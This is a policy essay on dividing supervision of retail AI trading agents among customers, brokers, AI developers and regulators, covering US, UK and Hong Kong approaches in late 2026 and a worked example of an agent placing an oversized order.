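Only the customer knows what the agent is for. A broker might ask whether a customer really wanted $5,000 of an obscure cooling company, but the customer has to answer. The customer also receives the profits. People tend to take less care when they expect someone else to catch their mistakes, and a customer who has lost $300 to a careless instruction will probably write a better one next time.

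Customers have much less reason to worry about what their agents do to other people. Limited wealth can also make them careless. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that people who could not pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care, because others bear the rest. If a customer with $5,000 has an agent that disrupts trading in a small stock and costs strangers $200,000, suing the customer will recover little of the loss.

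Customers may also misjudge how well they are protected. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review that Britain's FCA commissioned from one of its departing officials, reports that about 26% of people surveyed trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, though few know that the usual routes to compensation won't apply. A fifth of UK adults are open to letting AI make decisions for them. Someone who wrongly expects compensation may well watch an agent less closely.

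### The broker as gatekeeper

Legal scholars call a private party a "gatekeeper" if it can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as an auditor does by refusing to approve false accounts. In a 1986 article, Reinier Kraakman set out four conditions for making gatekeepers legally responsible. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter the misconduct, and the gatekeeper must have too little private reason to prevent it. The gatekeeper must also be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has, and to detect it at a reasonable cost.

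Brokers meet the first two conditions fairly well. Fines don't deter software, and they do little to deter a customer who doesn't know what the agent is doing. A broker has some reason to stop a runaway agent, since an angry customer may leave, but the broker also earns money from the agent's trades.

Whether the third condition holds depends on the market. A customer who wants an agent to trade US shares needs some broker's cooperation, so if the duty applied to every broker, the customer could not avoid it by switching. The customer could still give the agent a password instead of using an approved connection, as some customers did before agent accounts existed. Crypto is different because an agent can hold its own wallet and trade without a broker.

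On the fourth condition, brokers can cheaply detect an order of unusual size or an agent that trades all night, but not whether an outside agent's strategy makes sense. Kraakman's test therefore supports a duty to supervise orders but gives little support to supervising strategies. The test is for misconduct, and many of an agent's errors are closer to accidents, so the argument about cheap prevention matters more here.

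Brokers have a good reason to resist paying for agents' mistakes. Suppose an agent buys 2,500 shares of XYZ at $10 when the customer wanted 25. If the price rises by 10%, the customer can keep a profit of about $2,500 and say nothing. If it falls by 10%, the customer can show the broker the original instruction and ask for the money back. If brokers refunded these losses, customers would keep the gains while brokers bore the losses, and some customers would invent instructions after the fact.

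A rule could remove most of that advantage by requiring the customer to report the error within, say, an hour of an alert, and by reversing the whole position whichever way the price had moved. An opportunist could still use that hour to see which way the price was going. Regulators could avoid the problem more completely by fining brokers for missing controls without making them refund every unwanted trade, since brokers can supervise trading without insuring customers against losses.

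### The case for the AI developer

The developer can correct errors in the model itself. If a model misreads one quantity in a thousand, better training could prevent those errors at every broker, including brokers that check orders poorly. Large developers can also afford to pay for harm. *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, 2024) argues that AI programs have no intentions for the law to judge, so the law should hold the people who design and use them to objective standards such as reasonable care. Under that approach, a court could ask whether a developer tested its model adequately for trading without having to decide what the model intended.

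The developer of a general-purpose model may not know whether a purchase is a real trade, a classroom exercise or a test with pretend money. To supervise trading continuously, the developer would have to monitor private conversations for financial content and assess it, which many customers would reasonably dislike. If the law made developers pay for bad trades, their simplest response would be to train models to refuse to trade at all. Customers who objected could download a model and run it on their own computers, where no developer could see or stop its trades.

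Duties about the model itself avoid most of these problems. A developer could test its models on trading instructions, publish the error rates, and announce updates without reading anyone's conversations. Developers of downloadable models could do the testing too, though they couldn't make users install a corrected version.

### The case for the regulator

Regulators don't earn money from trades, and they can require information from many brokers at once. Mills recommends that the FCA build an "agentic supervisory model", in which the regulator's own AI tools would look for patterns across firms and alert human supervisors. He argues that firms relying on the same few models may behave alike, and that nobody can see this by looking at one firm at a time. Such tools might have detected the rush into XYZ. The FCA apparently likes the idea, since Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered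 Supervision* reports that it plans to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its work and intervenes more quickly.

A regulator might also need stronger emergency powers. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes a speech on agentic trading that refers to stopping trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Existing market-wide halts respond to falling prices. To halt trading because of a faulty model, someone would have to establish quickly that the model was at fault, and regulators took months to reconstruct a 2010 crash that lasted minutes.

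A regulator could not watch 200,000 agents one by one at a sensible cost, and it would normally learn of a faulty trade after the customer had lost the money. It also doesn't pay for the losses when its supervision fails. Regulators are therefore a poor choice for supervising individual agents, but they can supervise activity across markets better than anyone else.

### The United States in late 2026

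US policy has left most of these choices open. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins called it a mistake to treat AI as unprecedented and in need of entirely new rules. He placed it in a line of tools that includes the telegraph and the electronic order book. Speaking for himself, not the Commission, he said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy and must tell investors how they use them. The SEC will not dictate which models firms use.

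Atkins acknowledged that opaque models make it harder to understand who decided what, and that errors in widely used tools could spread quickly. But he warned against rules that would make today's technology the standard for the future. His example of good regulation was the SEC's treatment of electronic trading systems in the 1990s. The agency let them develop for several years under case-by-case letters, then wrote rules that allowed them to register as brokers instead of full exchanges.

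That precedent supports starting with guidance, provided it comes soon. Robinhood's customers opened about 200,000 agent accounts in under six months, so waiting several years would leave many people without clear protection. Detailed technical rules for language models would probably become outdated, as Atkins suggests, but a duty to cap an agent's daily turnover would not, because it doesn't depend on how the agent works.

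In 2023, the SEC proposed stricter rules on conflicts of interest in software. The proposal covered almost any algorithm or model that brokers and advisers use to predict or steer investors' behavior, and critics complained that it could apply to a simple spreadsheet. The SEC later withdrew it along with more than a dozen others.

The SEC's proposed rule would probably have covered an agent in a broker's own app that nudged customers to trade more. It would have done little about an outside agent, which the broker doesn't use to communicate with anyone, or about an honest mistake in the size of an order. Its withdrawal removed a possible remedy for biased software, but the larger gap in supervision already existed.

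Seven House Democrats asked about that gap in a letter to Atkins on June 23, 2026. Their 13 questions included whether the SEC had formally approved any broker or developer before agents began trading, and whether it had required safeguards such as approval procedures, logs, ways to resolve disputes, and limits on deposits, positions and order size. They also asked what liability developers have, whether the SEC had studied herding among agents trained on similar data, and whether it had assessed agents acting on false information or on instructions hidden by attackers. The last question was whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

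Existing law partly settles the lawmakers' question of whether a customer's decision to use an outside agent reduces a broker's obligations. The decision doesn't reduce the broker's duty to check orders, though it may well keep Regulation Best Interest from applying. The questions about developers are harder, and SEC answers to them would be the most useful.

The SEC does not appear to have published an answer by early December, four months after the lawmakers' deadline. The signatories are in the House minority and cannot compel an answer on their own.

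### Britain in late 2026

Britain has been more specific, though the FCA says it does not plan extra regulations for AI and will rely on its existing frameworks. On November 24 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects from financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms.

A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system whether the firm builds it or buys it, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). The firm must be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, the firm must also avoid causing foreseeable harm to its customers.

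The FCA also tells firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. Firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent is allowed to do, and how the customer can get help. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders, and what liability they would take on. These expectations come much closer to covering Robinhood's outside agents than anything US regulators have published. But a firm could consider all these questions and still leave the risk with the customer.

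Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports the FCA's position that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorization, the British term for a license. Parliament draws the boundary by what a company does. Once an agent moves money or makes investment decisions, the company behind it must work out which of those activities need approval. The FCA said it would use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without authorization. It also acknowledged that the legal questions are complex when a language model draws on personal information.

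The FCA wants AI companies to state the limits of their models' financial guidance clearly and to back those statements with operational safeguards. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator also called for clear limits on agents and described good and poor practice. A notice like Robinhood's, which tells customers that agents may make mistakes but promises no monitoring, would meet the FCA's expectation on disclosure but not on safeguards.

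Mills suggests how firms could do what the FCA asks. He describes five roles for a person working with AI, from operating it as a tool to observing it as it acts within set limits. A customer who approves each trade is in the fourth role, and one who has turned approvals off is in the fifth. He finds that existing rules work well for the first three roles but come under strain in the last two, which cover all agent accounts.

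He proposes giving agents verifiable identities and "bounded and revocable mandates". A mandate is a structured record of what an agent may do, with its scope, its limits and a way to cancel it. For XYZ, the mandate might allow one purchase a day of up to $300 until the end of January. A broker that held this record could reject an order for $25,000 without reading the customer's conversation or understanding the model. The mandate could also help the customer in court, because the broker would have trouble arguing that it had no reason to know the agent had exceeded its authority.

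Mills also wants the FCA, within three to six months of his July report, to review the general-purpose AI tools outside its authority. He suggests that the FCA ask the government for stronger powers if the evidence supports doing so. In October the FCA was incorporating six of his recommendations into existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

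UK Finance (2025), which represents banks and other financial firms, argued that regulators should not add rules prematurely and should target points of genuine uncertainty. That is a fair standard, and who has to stop a customer's own agent seems to be one such point.

### Hong Kong in late 2026

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission plans guidance on AI agents. Its survey of 20 large financial groups in July and August found that 30% already used agents in their business and another 25% were running pilots, according to 证券时报's *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (2026). Most used them to find information, draft documents, write software or run operations, and some used them in trading-related work.

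The SFC's chief executive, Julia Leung, said it would be impractical for a person to review every intermediate step an agent takes. According to 金融界's *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升 将按情况就代理型AI的采用提供额外指引* (2026), the SFC's guidance on AI agents will set out principles that keep people accountable throughout the process. Firms could give agents more freedom in tasks with small, reversible effects, such as back-office work, but would need stricter safeguards when agents give advice, make portfolio decisions or execute trades. Leung also warned that AI may develop faster than regulators can assess it and set standards.

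It is sensible to supervise tasks more strictly when a firm can't easily undo them, and by that measure trading needs some of the strictest supervision. If an agent buys shares by mistake, the price may have moved by the time anyone notices, and the seller has a right to keep the money.

Hong Kong's financial secretary, Paul Chan, said that an AI agent can carry out tasks, but the institution that deploys it must answer for what it does, as Now財經台's *【金融科技周】陳茂波:金融機構需承擔AI代理監管責任* (2026) reports. Separately, the city's banking regulator is exploring safeguards for autonomous financial transactions through Project SAGE, which Cheng (2026) describes in *Know your agent*.

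Atkins, the FCA and Chan agree that a firm answers for an AI tool it deploys. That largely makes a broker responsible for an agent inside its own app, although the broker may still argue that the customer deployed the agent by switching it on. Responsibility for an outside agent remains mostly unsettled, because the customer deploys it. FINRA's suggestions to brokers have the same gap. Of these regulators, only the FCA has told firms in any detail to prepare for agents that their customers bring.

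### One wrong order, step by step

The parties could divide the work of supervision, and the following example shows how they might do so. A customer has $30,000 in an agent account and tells an outside agent to buy 25 shares of XYZ every Monday, at about $10 each. The agent can place orders without the customer's approval. The developer updates the model over a weekend, and on Monday the agent orders 2,500 shares. By Wednesday the price has fallen to $8.

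Under today's arrangements, the order may well go through because the account has enough money to cover it. The customer then gets a routine notification of a completed trade and loses $5,000 instead of $50.

If supervisory duties were divided, the developer would act first. Before releasing the update, it would run several thousand trading instructions through the new model and compare the resulting orders with the instructions. It would fix any fault it found or publish the error rate, and the connection to the broker would identify the new version.

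When opening the account, the customer would fill in a short form that lets the agent buy only XYZ, for no more than $300 a week. Customers who skipped the form would get the broker's default limits, which ought to be low.

On Monday the broker's server compares the agent's order for 2,500 shares with the form and rejects it. The broker doesn't need to know why the agent wanted that many. The agent may then ask for 1,250 shares, and then for 600. After the third refusal the server blocks the agent's purchases and sends an alert that looks and sounds different from an ordinary notification. Only the customer can lift the block.

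Regulators act last. If a developer's update caused AI agents to place 200 wrong orders in one day, and ten brokers each received 20 of them, each broker might mistake its share for ordinary customer error. With reports from all ten, FINRA could see that the same model version had written every order. It could then ask the developer to withdraw the update and ask brokers to suspend agents running on it until then.

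Suppose a software fault has disabled the broker's check, much as a bug disabled Citigroup's duplicate check, and the purchase goes through. The broker should bear the extra loss of $4,950, because it failed at something only it could do. If the customer had raised the limit to $30,000 despite a clear warning, the customer should bear that loss. If the customer saw the alert on Monday and kept the shares hoping for a profit, the customer should also bear any losses after that point. A developer that knew about the fault and released the update anyway should share the cost, but today the broker has no contract with an outside agent's developer under which to claim it. Congress or the SEC would have to create that right.

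The broker's check is the most important safeguard in this example because it stops the order even if the developer tests nothing and the regulator never looks. The check needs a limit to compare orders against. For an agent told to find little-known AI suppliers, the form might allow $1,000 per company and $5,000 a week. An agent that misread a press release and bought shares in the wrong company would stay within those limits, and the customer would bear the loss, as with a bad tip from a friend. The limits would also not catch 7,000 agents buying the same stock, so only the regulators could respond to the rush.

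Divided duties can also make each party careless. A broker may assume that the developer has tested the model, while the developer assumes that the broker will reject bad orders. Citigroup had hard blocks, soft warnings and two monitoring teams, and still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. Each party's duty therefore has to apply whether or not the other safeguards have worked. Under the Market Access Rule, brokers must already have their own controls even if their customers have them too.

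### Cost, small customers and closed models

An annual review cost of $31 per account is 0.3% of a $10,000 account, about what many automated advisers charge to manage a portfolio. On a $2,000 account it is nearly 1.6%, and a broker might decide that such accounts aren't worth having. It could set a minimum deposit, which would cut off people with little money from tools still available to wealthier investors, much as the old $25,000 rule did for day traders.

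Brokers could avoid most of this cost by basing each account's level of review on what its agent can do. An agent in a $2,000 cash account that holds only shares can make roughly one round trip a day, so automatic limits would be enough to protect its owner without human review. Agents that borrow, trade options or futures, or keep buy and sell orders open at the same time need closer attention. If only a fifth of accounts needed human review, the average cost would fall to about $6. India's lighter rules for slow algorithms follow a similar idea, though a threshold based on daily turnover and borrowing would suit AI agents better than one based on speed.

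The fixed costs would be harder for small brokers to bear. Suppose the software for recording mandates and model versions costs $3 million a year to build and run. A broker with 200,000 agent accounts would pay $15 for each, while one with 2,000 would pay $1,500. The duty would therefore favor the largest brokers unless small firms bought the software from a shared supplier. The Market Access Rule already allows this for order checks, as long as the broker controls the settings.

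Brokers are right that they cannot inspect the models their customers bring. If the law made them vouch for those models anyway, brokers would probably allow only their own agents. Customers would then have fewer models to choose from, and their supplier would earn money when they trade. Requiring brokers to check orders against a mandate would not have this effect, because the check requires only the mandate and the order.

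Some customers will run models that nobody can identify, including models they have modified themselves. A broker could accept those agents with lower default limits and raise the limits after some months of orderly trading. The broker would have to judge each agent by its orders alone, and that record would be a poor guide if the customer had changed models in the meantime.
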